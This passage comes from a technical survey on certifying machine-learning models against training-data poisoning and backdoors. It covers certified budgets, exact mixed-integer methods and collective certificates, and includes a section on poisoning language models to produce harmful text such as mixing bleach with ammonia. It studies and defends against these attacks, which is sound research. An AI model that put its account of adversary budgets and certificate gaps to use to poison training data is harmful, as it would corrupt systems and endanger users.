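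A poisoning certificate and an ordinary certificate for altered inputs don't together imply this guarantee. The earlier classifier with margin 2a − b is an example, at the input a = 0.6, b = 0.5. If poisoning can move each of the two weights, 2 and −1, by up to 0.2, the worst margin on the unaltered input is 1.8 × 0.6 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.48. If the weights stay fixed and the adversary can shift each feature by 0.2, the worst margin is 2 × 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.1. Both margins are positive, but when both changes are allowed, the worst margin is 1.8 × 0.4 − 1.2 × 0.7 = −0.12, and the guarantee fails.

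Requiring the guarantee to hold for every altered input in V(x) can reduce the number of certified predictions more than requiring it for every feasible dataset. In a test on retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues could certify fewer than half of the predictions once the adversary could change pixels by 0.009, even with no poisoning. They note that a tighter method for the altered inputs would give stronger results. The certificate also covers only the inputs in V(x). If V(x) contains only barely visible pixel changes to a photograph of a road, the certificate doesn't cover a photograph of the same road with a traffic cone on it.

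A system can avoid the second "for every" if it can compute a stability certificate for each input as it arrives. When an input contains a trigger, the certificate applies to the triggered input itself, so if certification succeeds, the poison didn't cause the answer. But the developer can't know in advance which triggered inputs will get a certificate.

### Possible worlds

Database researchers developed a similar guarantee that doesn't involve an adversary. If a table is missing someone's age, each way of filling the blank gives a different complete table, called a possible world. A "certain answer" to a query is one that appears in the results for every possible world.

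*Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* (Karlaš, Li and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to training data. Each record has a known label and a finite list of candidate feature values, and choosing one candidate for each record gives a possible world. A test input has a certain prediction if the classifiers trained on all the possible worlds give it the same label. The paper also gives fast ways to check this for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by the most similar training records.

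Missing data can be treated like poisoning, with the possible worlds in place of T(D), except that the developer knows which values are in doubt, and all of them may be wrong at once. With poisoning, the developer knows only that at most n records are bad. If 100 of 1,000 records lack an age, filling the blanks with guesses gives a nominal dataset D, and every possible world is within 100 replacements of it. By the containment rule, a replacement certificate for n = 100 would therefore cover every possible world. But it would also have to cover changes to any other 100 records, including their labels, so certification may well fail when a direct analysis of the missing ages would succeed.

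Karlaš and colleagues assume that the true value is always among the candidates, which plays the same role as assuming that C is in T(D). Under that assumption, if the prediction for every input in a validation set is certain, cleaning the training data can't change any of those predictions, so the developer can skip it. They also count how many possible worlds lead to each predicted class, and use the counts to choose which records to clean first.

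Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Uncertain Data*, allow both features and labels to be uncertain and study models that predict numbers. They look for the range of the models' predictions rather than asking whether all the models agree. For example, suppose a model predicts the average of four ages. If three of the ages are 30, 40 and 50 and the fourth is between 20 and 60, the prediction is between 35 and 45.

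### Where the budget comes from

The developer has to justify the values of n, ε and ν by how the data was collected, because the mathematics takes them as given. Drews and colleagues motivate a small number of malicious records by pointing to crowdsourcing and online repositories, where outsiders can contribute some of the data but not all of it. Suppose a platform accepts at most 20 records per account, and the developer thinks an attacker could control five accounts. The attacker could then add at most 100 records, which is a symmetric difference of at most 100. The platform can enforce the limit of 20, but the figure of five accounts is a guess, and the guarantee may not hold if the attacker controls more.

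Knowing where the data came from can also shrink T(D). In their retinal scan experiment, Sosnin and colleagues treated only one newly added class of images as suspect. A company that takes its own photographs but pays contractors to label them has good reason to consider only label attacks.

A small ε is harder to justify. It usually represents changes too slight for a person to notice, which restricts an adversary only if someone compares the records with the originals. New records that an adversary contributes have no originals, so this restriction doesn't apply to them.

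A developer can also postpone choosing n by computing how many changes each prediction survives. *Deep Partition Aggregation* gives such a number for every test input. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, compute lower and upper bounds on the number of label changes needed to alter the classification of a chosen test point, because the exact number is hard to compute. If the bounds are 40 and 70, fewer than 40 changes cannot alter the classification, some set of 70 can, and whether 50 can is unknown. The developer still has to judge whether an attacker could change 40 labels.

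A prediction may change with the first replacement beyond the certified budget, or it may survive thousands more. A certificate also does not extend to other kinds of changes. For example, a certificate against 600 label flips does not guarantee that the prediction will stay the same if a single image is altered.

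## Proving a property and bounding an optimum

The guarantee "P holds for the model trained on every dataset in T(D)" is either true or false, but most certification methods compute a number. Sosnin and colleagues choose an objective J, which is a number computed from the trained parameters that the adversary wants to make large, and turn the guarantee into an optimisation problem:

maximise J(M(D̃)) over all D̃ in T(D).

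The maximum measures the worst damage the adversary can do. To prove P from it, the developer needs a threshold b that connects J to P.

### How J, b and P fit together

Suppose every model θ with J(θ) ≤ b has property P. If the maximum of J(M(D̃)) over T(D) is at most b, then every model trained on a feasible dataset has P, which proves the guarantee.

The converse needs a further condition, which is that P also implies J(θ) ≤ b. In that case, if the guarantee is true, J is at most b on every feasible dataset, so the maximum is at most b too. When the implication runs both ways, the guarantee is true exactly when the maximum is at most b. (If T(D) is infinite, there may be no largest value, only a limit that the values approach. Both arguments still work with that limit in place of the maximum.)

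In the five-label example, P holds when θ is at least 0.4. The adversary wants θ to be low, so we can take J = −θ and b = −0.4, which makes J ≤ b equivalent to P. One flip can lower θ to 0.45, so the maximum of J is −0.45 and the guarantee is true. Two flips can lower θ to 0.30, so the maximum is −0.30 and the guarantee is false.

A cautious developer might choose b = −0.5 instead. A maximum of at most −0.5 would still prove P, because any model with θ of at least 0.5 outputs class 1. But the one-flip maximum is −0.45, which is above −0.5. P holds on all six feasible datasets, but the developer can't certify it even after solving the optimisation problem exactly, because this b is stricter than P.

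### One comparison for each rival class

A classifier with several classes needs one objective for each rival of the right class. Let t be the right class for an input x. For each rival class k, let

Jₖ(θ) = (score of k) − (score of t).

The prediction is right if every Jₖ is negative. With ten classes, this gives nine maximisation problems, each with a threshold of 0. The developer can solve them separately, because the prediction is right on every feasible dataset exactly when no rival class scores at least as high as t on any of them.

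If the classifier breaks ties in the rival's favour, Jₖ ≤ 0 doesn't imply P, so the maximum must be strictly below 0. For this reason, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) count an exact tie as a mistake in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*.

Bounding the difference between two scores is better than bounding each score separately. Suppose T(D) has only two datasets. The model trained on one scores the right class 5 and its rival 4, and the model trained on the other scores them 3 and 2. The right class leads by 1 both times, so the maximum of J is −1 and the prediction is safe. A simpler test that Sosnin and colleagues describe compares the lowest possible score of the predicted class with the highest possible score of each rival. Here it compares 3 with 4 and fails, although no single dataset produces both scores.

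### Proved, refuted or undecided

The exact maximum is usually too hard to find, so most methods compute an upper bound U on it. Training on any one feasible dataset gives a lower bound, and an attack is a search for a dataset that makes this lower bound high. There are three possible outcomes.

| What the developer has | What follows |
|---|---|
| An upper bound U at or below b | P holds on every feasible dataset |
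| A feasible dataset on which P fails | The guarantee is false |
| An upper bound U above b, and no such dataset | Nothing |

Suppose a rough method, applied to the five labels with a budget of one flip, returns U = −0.42. This is above the true maximum of −0.45 but below −0.4, so it proves P. A rougher method might return −0.35, which is too high to prove P even though P is true. With two flips, the method might return −0.20, which is also too high, but here P is false. The developer can't distinguish these two cases from the bounds alone. Retraining with two of the 1s flipped gives θ = 0.30, which shows that P is false in the two-flip case.

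An input without a certificate is therefore not necessarily vulnerable. Sosnin and colleagues checked this on a problem with 128 training records and at most one label flip, which was small enough for them to retrain the model on every feasible dataset. They found a narrow band of inputs that their bounds failed to certify, even though no flip could change the predictions there.

A dataset refutes P only if it is feasible and the model trained on it violates P. Pushing J above b is not enough, since one flip raises J to −0.45, above the cautious threshold b = −0.5, but the model still outputs class 1. Many methods enclose all the reachable parameters in a larger set, and a model in that set that violates P is a refutation only if training on a feasible dataset produces it.

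An exact method removes the undecided outcome. Sabanayagam and colleagues minimise the margin, −J, over all permitted label flips. They prove that the prediction is robust if this minimum is above zero and not robust otherwise. Their result is exact for an idealised neural network with infinitely wide layers, but holds only with high probability for wide networks of finite size.

### The smallest budget that breaks the property

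So far we have fixed the budget n and maximized J. We can also fix P and find the smallest n that lets the adversary break it. For the five labels, we can find this n from the lowest θ at each budget.

| Budget (flips) | Lowest θ | Maximum of J | P holds on every feasible dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.60 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.45 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.30 | No |
| 3 | 0.15 | −0.15 | No |
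| 4 | 0 | 0 | No |

The smallest budget that breaks P is two flips. The feasible set for a larger budget contains the one for a smaller budget, so the maximum of J never falls as n grows, and P stays broken at every larger budget. The guarantee for budget n is therefore true exactly when n is less than the smallest breaking budget, which makes the two forms equivalent. An exact method that returns only "yes" or "no" for a given n can find the smallest breaking budget by repeatedly halving the range, which takes at most ten runs for 1,000 records.

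In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) define the certified radius of a prediction as the largest number of label flips that can't change it. To find the radius, they compute the fewest flips that would change the prediction to each rival class, take the smallest of these numbers and subtract one. For example, if it takes 12 flips to turn "cat" into "dog" and 30 to turn it into "fox", the radius is 11.

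In this form, a sound method instead needs a lower bound on the smallest budget that breaks the property, and an attack provides an upper bound, as in Gupta and colleagues' work on linear classifiers.

Definitions of the radius also differ by one between papers. Ghitu and Wicker define it as the smallest number of changes that alters the output, which would give the cat prediction a radius of 12.

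A number is also more useful than a "yes" for the partition-and-vote methods that Mohgaonkar and colleagues study. If the developer knows how many flips each model's vote can withstand, they can work out the fewest flips needed to overturn the majority. A "yes" for one fixed number of flips isn't enough to work this out.

They make the calculation much faster by proving that the smallest modification that changes the ensemble's prediction can be found by making some rival overtake the current winner, without checking that the rival beats every other class. If "dog" overtakes "cat" but "fox" wins, the prediction has still changed, and changing it to "fox" directly can't require a larger modification. The score differences in the previous example work the same way, since they compare each rival only with t.

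### When the bounded value is not the property wanted

A bound on J is useful only if J is well chosen. For untargeted poisoning, Sosnin and colleagues use a natural choice, the average loss over a set of test inputs. The loss measures how bad a prediction is. For example, the hinge loss is 0 for a prediction that is right by a large enough margin, and at least 1 for one that is wrong.

Suppose a method proves that the average hinge loss over 100 test inputs is at most 0.1 for every feasible training dataset. The losses then add up to at most 10, and each wrong prediction has a loss of at least 1, so at most ten predictions can be wrong. The bound doesn't guarantee that any particular prediction is right, because that prediction could be one of the ten. It would have to be below 0.01 to do that, because the total would then be below 1 and no prediction could be wrong. A high average doesn't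 show that any predictions are wrong, since all 100 are right if each has a loss of 0.9.

For targeted poisoning, Sosnin and colleagues define J as the share of test inputs whose output is outside a safe set. If the correct label is the only safe output, J is the error rate. An upper bound of 30% on J then gives a certified accuracy of 70%, which is a proved lower bound on accuracy over the test set.

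When a model predicts numbers, someone must also choose how much error to tolerate. A prediction of household electricity use, for example, will almost never equal the true value, so "correct" has no meaning without a tolerance. In their electricity experiment, Sosnin and colleagues bound the mean squared error without setting a threshold. If such a bound were 0.04, it would prove that the model is good enough for a grid operator who can tolerate 0.05. It would leave the question undecided for an operator who can tolerate only 0.03, because the bound may be loose. Publishing the bound itself lets different users compare it with their own thresholds.

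The mean squared error is also an average, so it can be small even when one error is large. If it is at most 0.04 over 100 predictions, the squared errors add up to at most 4, so one prediction could be off by 2. For a steering model, a developer would probably prefer a property such as "the predicted angle for this image is within 2 degrees of the recorded one". This needs two objectives, the predicted angle minus the recorded one and the recorded angle minus the predicted one, each with b = 2.

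### Bounding the worst-case loss in 2017

Steinhardt and colleagues used this approach to find an upper bound on the worst test loss, meaning the average loss on new inputs after the most damaging attack. In their setting, the adversary sees the clean data and adds poisoned records, equal in number to a fraction ε of the clean ones. The developer then discards outliers and trains a linear classifier on the remaining data.

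They begin by replacing the test loss with the average loss on the clean training records, which relies on their first assumption, that the dataset is large enough for the two to be close. Next they add the loss on the poisoned records that got past the filter. Since a loss is never negative, this step cannot lower the total and needs no assumption. Finally, they pretend the developer trains on all the clean records, including any the filter would have discarded. This relies on their second assumption, that the outliers in the clean data have little effect on the model.

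Training now returns the model with the lowest total loss on the clean records and the surviving poison. Its total is therefore no higher than that of any other model the developer could have chosen, such as some fixed model θ₀. The worst the adversary can do to θ₀ is to add many copies of the single record that θ₀ handles worst, among those that can pass the filter. This gives

worst test loss ≲ (average loss of θ₀ on the clean data) + ε × (loss of θ₀ on the worst record that passes the filter),

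where ≲ means "at most, approximately". For example, if θ₀ has an average loss of 0.02 on the clean data and a loss of 0.2 on the worst record, and ε is 0.3, the bound is 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08. No retraining is necessary, because the argument covers every possible set of poisoned records at once.

The upper bound holds for any θ₀, so Steinhardt and colleagues search for the θ₀ that makes it smallest. At each step, they find the worst record for the current model and then adjust the model to fit it better. The records they collect form an actual attack, which gives a lower bound. On two image datasets, handwritten 1s and 7s and photographs of dogs and fish, the two bounds on the training loss were nearly equal. The upper bound stayed below 0.1 even with ε = 0.3. Since every wrong prediction has a hinge loss of at least 1, this limits the error rate to about 10%. The worst attack they tried produced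 an error rate of 4%.

The bounds are approximate rather than strictly sound because either assumption can fail in the adversary's favour. If the model fits the training data better than it fits new inputs, the test loss is higher than the training loss and may exceed the bound. If the filter discards clean records that the model needed, the model the developer trains may be worse than the one in the argument. The upper bound also depends on training finding the model with the lowest loss. This is realistic for the linear classifiers that Steinhardt and colleagues use, but they warn that an adversary might steer a neural network's training towards a worse solution, which would invalidate the upper bound.

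The low bounds on the image datasets also assumed a filter that uses the true centre of each class. A real developer has to estimate the centres from data that include the poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues did this, an attack with ε = 0.3 shifted the estimated centres and raised the error on handwritten digits to 40%, compared with a certified limit of 7% for the ideal filter. That limit doesn't apply to the realistic filter, because the filter is part of the training procedure M and the certificate covered a different M. With ε at or below 0.05, the digit classifier was still safe with the realistic filter.

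Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using the method to compare defences at the design stage rather than to give guarantees about a deployed model, because it needs the clean data. A year later, Koh and colleagues left open whether their improved attacks could help tighten the bounds.

### Correct predictions and stable ones

A developer can certify a prediction as correct (always right) or only as stable (always the same), using almost the same calculation. For correctness, t in the score differences above is the true class, and for stability it is the class predicted by the model trained on D.

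Every certified correct prediction is also stable, since D is itself feasible and all the feasible datasets lead to the same right answer. A stable prediction is correct only if the model trained on D gets it right. Suppose that model gets 90 of 100 test inputs right, and that 70 of its predictions are certified stable, 66 of them right and 4 wrong. Those 70 predictions are the same whichever feasible dataset the developer uses, so the accuracy is always between 66% and 96%. The proof doesn't show whether the other 30 predictions can change.

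Certifying correctness requires the right answer, so it is mainly useful on a labelled test set. A deployed system can certify stability for each new input, because doing so requires no label. Checking stability also separates the effect of the altered data from mistakes the model would have made anyway.

Sosnin and colleagues define both terms over a valid parameter domain, a set that contains all the parameters that training on a feasible dataset can produce, and usually many that it can't. A prediction that is correct for every feasible dataset can therefore fail to be certified if an unreachable model in the set gets it wrong. The number of certified predictions depends on both the model and how tightly the method encloses the reachable parameters.

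### Stable text and valid text

Stability is often too strict for a language model, which can give the same advice in many different words. Ghitu and Wicker therefore define two properties for generated text. A token is stable if no feasible dataset changes it. An answer is valid if no feasible dataset makes the model produce an output on a list of harmful outputs.

In their chemistry example, changing "2.3g of CuSO4" to "2.2g of CuSO3" could ruin the experiment, so every token matters and stability is the right property. In their cleaning example, an answer that begins with "To" instead of "You" is just as good, but one that recommends mixing bleach with ammonia is dangerous, so the developer needs validity.

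An adversary usually has to change more data to break validity than to break stability, because any new winner breaks stability, but only a harmful winner breaks validity. Suppose ten models vote on the next token, giving 5 votes to A, 4 to B and 1 to C, and each altered record lets the adversary control one model. Changing one vote from A to B makes B the winner, so A isn't stable against even one alteration. If C is the only harmful token, the adversary has to raise C above both A and B. The smallest change that does this moves two votes from A and one from B to C, which gives C 4 votes and leaves A and B with 3 each. This takes three alterations, so the output remains valid under any two.

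Ghitu and Wicker's experiments show a similar difference. They trained 20 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model on separate parts of a human preference dataset. With a budget of 5, they certified the first token as stable for 70% of prompts and as valid for 99%. The two tests used different randomness settings, so the comparison is rough.

Validity covers only the harmful outputs on the list. A proof that the model will not produce "mix bleach with ammonia" doesn't cover "combine ammonia and bleach" unless the developer also lists that phrase. Stability needs no list, but it preserves whatever the model already outputs. If the available data are poisoned and the model trained on them outputs "mix bleach with ammonia", a stability certificate proves only that it will keep doing so.

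The two properties differ more for longer outputs. An answer is stable only if every token is, so the adversary needs only enough budget to change the token that is easiest to change. To produce a whole harmful sentence, the adversary has to get every token of it from the same altered dataset, which takes at least as much budget as the token that is hardest to produce. Ghitu and Wicker nevertheless use the smallest token radius for both properties. For validity this is sound but conservative, because it requires blocking every token of the harmful sentence when blocking one would be enough.

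### One prediction or a whole test set

A pointwise certificate covers one test input, while a collective certificate covers a set of them and uses the fact that the model predicting on all of them was trained on the same altered dataset. Using this fact can make a large difference to certified accuracy.

Suppose a company predicts whether customers will renew a subscription. The model predicts "renew" (1) for a customer if most training labels from the customer's town are 1. The training data contain three labels from town A (1, 1, 0) and three from town B (1, 1, 0). The test set has one customer from each town, and both will renew. The adversary may flip one training label.

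| Alteration | Feasible datasets | Customer in A | Customer in B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or one 0 becomes 1 | 3 | Right | Right | 2 of 2 |
| One 1 in town A becomes 0 | 2 | Wrong | Right | 1 of 2 |
| One 1 in town B becomes 0 | 2 | Right | Wrong | 1 of 2 |

Some feasible dataset makes the prediction for test input A wrong, and another makes the prediction for test input B wrong, so neither prediction gets a pointwise certificate. Counting pointwise certificates gives a certified accuracy of 0 of 2. But no feasible dataset makes both predictions wrong, so the worst-case accuracy is 1 of 2, which an exact collective certificate proves.

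In general, let eᵢ(D̃) be 1 if training on D̃ makes prediction i wrong, and 0 otherwise. Then

max over D̃ of (e₁(D̃) + e₂(D̃) + …) ≤ (max over D̃ of e₁(D̃)) + (max over D̃ of e₂(D̃)) + …

The adversary on the left must choose one dataset for all the predictions, while the adversary on the right may choose a different dataset for each, which is impossible when one model makes them all. The pointwise count is therefore always a sound lower bound on accuracy, but often a loose one. The two sides are equal when a single dataset spoils every prediction that can be spoiled.

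Sabanayagam and colleagues measured the difference on scientific papers linked by citations. They trained graph neural networks, which classify each paper partly by the papers it is linked to, on 20 labelled papers. When an adversary could flip four of those labels, pointwise certification could not show that any prediction was stable, but collective certification showed that more than 40% of the predictions would stay the same under any single attack. Both calculations are exact for the idealised networks they studied, so loose bounds can't explain the difference. Although the adversary could change any one of these predictions, no single attack could change 60% of them.

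The gain can be smaller. In Ghitu and Wicker's experiments with a model of 2 billion parameters and a budget of 5, a collective certificate raised the share of stable first tokens from 45% to 54%. This is probably because the same 20 models vote on every prompt, so an adversary who controls five of them can use all five against every prompt at once. In the subscription example, each prediction depends on different records, so the adversary has to choose which predictions to attack.

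Collective certificates are harder to compute. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, certify ensembles whose members train on different samples of the data. Finding the largest number of predictions that one attack can change is NP-hard, so they divide the test inputs into groups, find the worst case for each group and add up the results. The total is still a valid upper bound, but a looser one, because it allows a different attack on each group. With one input per group, the method is the same as pointwise certification.

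Larger groups should give better bounds, but only if the computer has time to solve them. Chen and colleagues allowed two seconds per input on small photographs and looked at predictions that an attack could change. At the adversary's smallest budget, groups of 75 certified 17.6% of these predictions and groups of 200 certified 8.2%. At eight times that budget, the adversary could change every prediction in a group of 75, so groups of that size certified none, while groups of 200 certified 2%.

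The choice between pointwise and collective certificates depends on what the adversary wants. A hospital worried about attacks on individual patients needs pointwise certificates, because a proof that most other scans were read correctly doesn't help a patient whose scan was misread. If the adversary wants to make the model unreliable overall, a collective certificate shows the possible damage more realistically.

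A collective certificate can also show that an attack fails when it must succeed on several predictions. Ghitu and Wicker give the example of a user who receives a dangerous answer and asks, "Are you sure?" The attack succeeds only if the model then confirms the answer. In the subscription example, an adversary could easily change either prediction alone but could not make both wrong at the same time.

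This argument requires all the predictions to come from one trained model. If the company collects new data and retrains every week, the adversary could target town A one week and town B the next. Each model would still predict correctly for at least one of the two customers, but if the company contacts the customer in A in the first week and the customer in B in the second, both predictions could be wrong.

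## When exact answers can be computed

Retraining on every feasible dataset is practical when T(D) is small. With 128 labels and at most one flip, this requires 129 trainings, one for D and one for each possible flip. Ten flips among 1,000 labels would require 2.6 × 10²³ trainings, which would take more than eight billion years at a million per second.

If the training procedure M is a black box, the only way to find out what it predicts is to run it, as Karlaš and colleagues point out. A faster exact method therefore has to use something about how M works.

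### How hard the question is

A single feasible dataset on which P fails refutes the guarantee. If the records take discrete values and M runs in polynomial time, anyone can check such a dataset quickly by comparing it with D, retraining once and testing P. The question "Does P hold on every feasible dataset?" is therefore in coNP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is not known to be in NP, which requires such evidence for every "yes".

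For M in general, this question is not only in coNP but as hard as any question in coNP. Suppose the features store a logic formula with one variable for each training record, and M evaluates the formula using the labels as truth values. M then returns a model that outputs class 1 if the formula is true and class 0 otherwise. If the adversary can flip any number of labels, proving that the model outputs class 0 for every labeling the adversary can choose means proving that the formula can never be true, which is a standard coNP-complete problem.

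Nobody trains models that way, so it matters more whether realistic training is hard to certify. Gupta and colleagues prove that a related problem is NP-complete for linear classifiers. They start from a known hard problem, finding a small set of points in a graph that touches every link between points. Each point becomes a training record labelled −1, and each link becomes a record labelled +1. They choose the features so that a classifier can fit a link's record and still misclassify the test input only if the adversary flips the label of a point at either end of that link. The smallest number of flips that makes an attack possible then equals the size of the smallest such set. For a triangle, both are two. As printed, the proof works only for linear classifiers without a constant term, but adding many copies of an all-zero record labelled +1 repairs it.

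However, Gupta and colleagues' adversary doesn't know the training procedure. Their attack counts as possible if any linear classifier fits all the altered labels and gets the test input wrong, whether or not a particular M would return that classifier. Mohgaonkar and colleagues fix the training procedure, but for idealised networks with infinitely wide layers. They report that finding the fewest label flips that force one chosen class is NP-hard. Neither result covers stochastic gradient descent on an ordinary network with a fixed seed.

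More is known about the case of a fixed model and a perturbed input. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that finding a successful attack on a network built from ReLU units is NP-complete, and that proving there is none is coNP-complete. (A ReLU unit passes on positive values and turns negative ones into 0.) The backdoor guarantee is at least as hard to prove, because the fixed-model problem is the special case in which the budget is zero and M returns its starting values.

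Marro and Lombardi also show that finding parameters that make a network robust, even on one input, belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe is harder still. Solving it means determining whether some parameters exist that withstand every attack. A developer searching for hyperparameters under which a poisoning guarantee holds faces a problem of the same form.

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP, which is an open question. Researchers used to make the stronger claim that many such problems need exponential time, based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproven assumption that solving a logic problem called 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch reported in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n)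 Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes it, with an algorithm that also counts the solutions and a proof formalised in the proof checker Lean.

The claim that exact certification must take exponential time has therefore lost its support, but exact certification hasn't become faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory. Even a practical version might not help with certification. A logic formula for a training run needs variables for all the intermediate results, so it may have billions of variables when there are only 100 labels. An algorithm whose running time is subexponential in the number of variables can still be slower than trying all 2¹⁰⁰ labellings.

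### Attack, training and test in one program

In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues published an exact method that expresses the adversary's choices, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem. This problem is a mixed-integer quadratic program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers and the constraints may multiply two unknowns.

| Part of the program | Unknowns | What the constraints enforce |
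|---|---|---|
| Data | For each record, its altered features and label, and a switch s that is 1 if the adversary changes it | The switches add up to at most n, and a record with s = 0 keeps its original values |
| Each record in each training step | Its score, loss and gradient, and switches for the bends in the loss and in any ReLU units | The ordinary formulas for the score, loss and gradient |
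| Each training step | The new parameters | Old parameters minus the step size times the average gradient |
| Test | A switch for each test input, giving the predicted class | The switch agrees with the sign of the score |

For a feature x that the adversary may move by up to ε, the data constraint is

x − εs ≤ x̃ ≤ x + εs.

If s is 0, x̃ has to equal x.

The switches for the bends work in a similar way. The hinge loss is max(0, r), where r is 1 minus the score if the label is 1, and 1 plus the score if the label is 0. Suppose r is known to lie between a negative number L and a positive number U. With a switch h, the constraints

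r ≤ loss ≤ r − L(1 − h) and 0 ≤ loss ≤ Uh

make the loss equal to r when h is 1, and 0 when h is 0. Constants such as L and U are known as big-M constants.

Because the weights are unknown during poisoned training, even a linear classifier's score multiplies two unknowns, the weights and the features. The loss multiplies the score by an unknown label, and the gradient multiplies the label, the switch h and the features. A quadratic program can't contain a product of three unknowns directly, but a new variable can represent the product of two of them and then be multiplied by the third. Deeper networks add more products at every layer. If the adversary can change only labels, the features are constants and some of the products disappear.

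### Primal and dual bounds

Once the data are fixed, the training constraints determine everything else. Any solution that satisfies all the constraints therefore contains a feasible dataset and the model that training on it produces, so it is an actual attack. The damage the attack does is a lower bound on the worst case, called a primal bound. Sosnin and colleagues point out that a developer can also give the solver published attacks as starting solutions.

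The solver finds an upper bound, called the dual bound, by dropping some of the requirements, such as by letting a switch take the value 0.3 instead of 0 or 1. This still allows every real attack, along with some impossible ones, so the maximum can only stay the same or rise. Every dual bound is therefore a certificate, even if the solver stops early.

Suppose the five-label model faces 100 test inputs, all of class 1, and the adversary may flip one training label. The lowest θ the adversary can reach is 0.45, which is above the threshold of 0.4, so the true maximum number of errors is 0. Let e be 1 if the model gets a given test input wrong, and 0 otherwise, and let U be an upper limit on θ. The program can link them through

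θ ≤ 0.4e + U(1 − e),

which allows an error only if θ is at most 0.4. (A real program also subtracts a tiny amount to handle ties.)

The solver begins by letting e take any value from 0 to 1. The best choice of U is 0.75, the highest θ that one flip can produce. With this U and θ at 0.45, e can be as high as 0.857, so the e values for the 100 inputs can add up to 85.7. This proves that at most 85 predictions are wrong, a valid but weak bound. With an unnecessarily high limit of U = 4, the bound is 98.

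The solver then splits the problem in two, with e = 1 for the first test input in one branch and e = 0 in the other. The first branch requires θ to be at most 0.4, which is impossible, so the solver discards it. Repeating this for the other inputs brings the upper bound down to 0. D is a feasible dataset with 0 errors, so the lower bound is also 0 and the answer is exact. This procedure is called branch and bound. In a larger problem, the solver may discard few branches early, and the number of branches can then grow exponentially.

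### What an hour of computing could settle

Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on three small datasets. All the models were linear, and the solver had one hour and eight processor threads for each problem.

| Dataset | Training and test records | Task | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 80 and 20 | Tell two species of iris apart | Replaces 8 records with any others in a fixed range |
| Diabetes | 320 and 89 | Predict how far the disease has progressed | Changes 50 labels by up to 0.5 each |
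| Halfmoons | 100 and 40 | Separate two interlocking crescents of points | Flips labels |

Even these problems lead to large programs. On Iris, training made four passes through the data in batches of 20, for a total of 16 steps. Those steps process a record 320 times, and the program needs a separate copy of the score, loss and gradient each time.

The researchers used Iris to test ways of speeding up the solver. If any of the 80 records may be replaced, the program has to allow extreme values for all of them, which makes the big-M constants large and the dual bound weak. They therefore added eight free records for the adversary to fill in, with switches that select which original records' gradients to replace, so the originals keep their known values and tight limits. They also solved smaller optimisation problems beforehand to tighten the limits on the test scores. Both changes lowered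 the dual bound faster but did little to find better attacks, so the researchers added a search that repeatedly swaps a few of the poisoned records for clean ones and retrains. With this search, the solver needed much less time to prove that it had found the worst attack.

On Diabetes, the solver found an optimal attack that changes 50 labels to make the training loss oscillate instead of settling. On Halfmoons, it proved optimality within the hour only for budgets below six label flips. For larger budgets, its certificates were still valid but may not be the best possible.

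The method could handle 50 altered labels on Diabetes but not six on Halfmoons. One likely reason is that the Diabetes model trains on squared error, which has no bends and so needs no switches during training, while the Halfmoons classifier needs a hinge switch every time it processes a record.

The Halfmoons result is also only slightly better than enumeration. Flipping up to four of the 100 labels gives about 4.1 million possible datasets, and flipping up to five gives about 79 million. The method's retraining search can already cover about four flips, so the rest of the program may have added only one more. The method's advantage is clearer on Iris and Diabetes, where the adversary chooses real numbers, so there are infinitely many datasets to try.

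### Wide networks and label flips

Sabanayagam and colleagues avoid following the training steps by studying networks with infinitely wide layers. Such a network, if trained on the hinge loss with a penalty on large weights in its last layer, makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, a kind of classifier. A support vector machine uses a function called a kernel to measure how strongly two inputs are related. Here, the kernel is the network's neural tangent kernel, Q. Its value for two inputs is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output at each input with respect to its weights, averaged over random starting weights. When Q is large, a training step on one input also changes the output for the other by a lot.

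The prediction for a test input t is the sign of

α₁y₁Q(t, 1) + α₂y₂Q(t, 2) + …,

where yᵢ is the label of training record i, either +1 or −1, and αᵢ is the weight that training gives it, between 0 and a constant C.

Label flips don't change the kernel, because it depends only on the features. The weights do change, but they are the solution to a convex optimisation problem, which has no false optima for training to get stuck in. Sabanayagam and colleagues can therefore replace the whole training process with the conditions that any solution must satisfy. These conditions contain products of labels and weights, but since a label is either +1 or −1, linear constraints can express the products exactly. If z stands for αy, the constraints

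−α ≤ z ≤ α and α − C(1 − y) ≤ z ≤ C(1 + y) − α

force z to equal α when y is +1, and −α when y is −1. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, with no products of unknowns left.

The program has a variable for every pair of labels, or 10,000 variables for 100 labels and 2.5 billion for the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, the method is practical for up to a few hundred labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) puts the limit lower, at 20 to 40 labels and two classes.

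The same paper reports that its own inexact method certifies more predictions than the exact method when the adversary may alter 10% of the labels of a citation network. This is possible because the two methods certify different models, and a model whose fragility is computed exactly may still be more fragile than another model.

Exact certificates are especially useful for comparing models. When an incomplete method certifies less for one network than for another, the first network may be more fragile, or its bounds may just be looser. Using exact certificates, Sabanayagam and colleagues showed that a single label flip halves the accuracy of one graph network on a small social network, and that removing the model's ReLU units makes it much more robust on that data. They also found that, for most of the designs they tested, robustness plateaus over a range of medium budgets.

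### Replacing the solver with a sort

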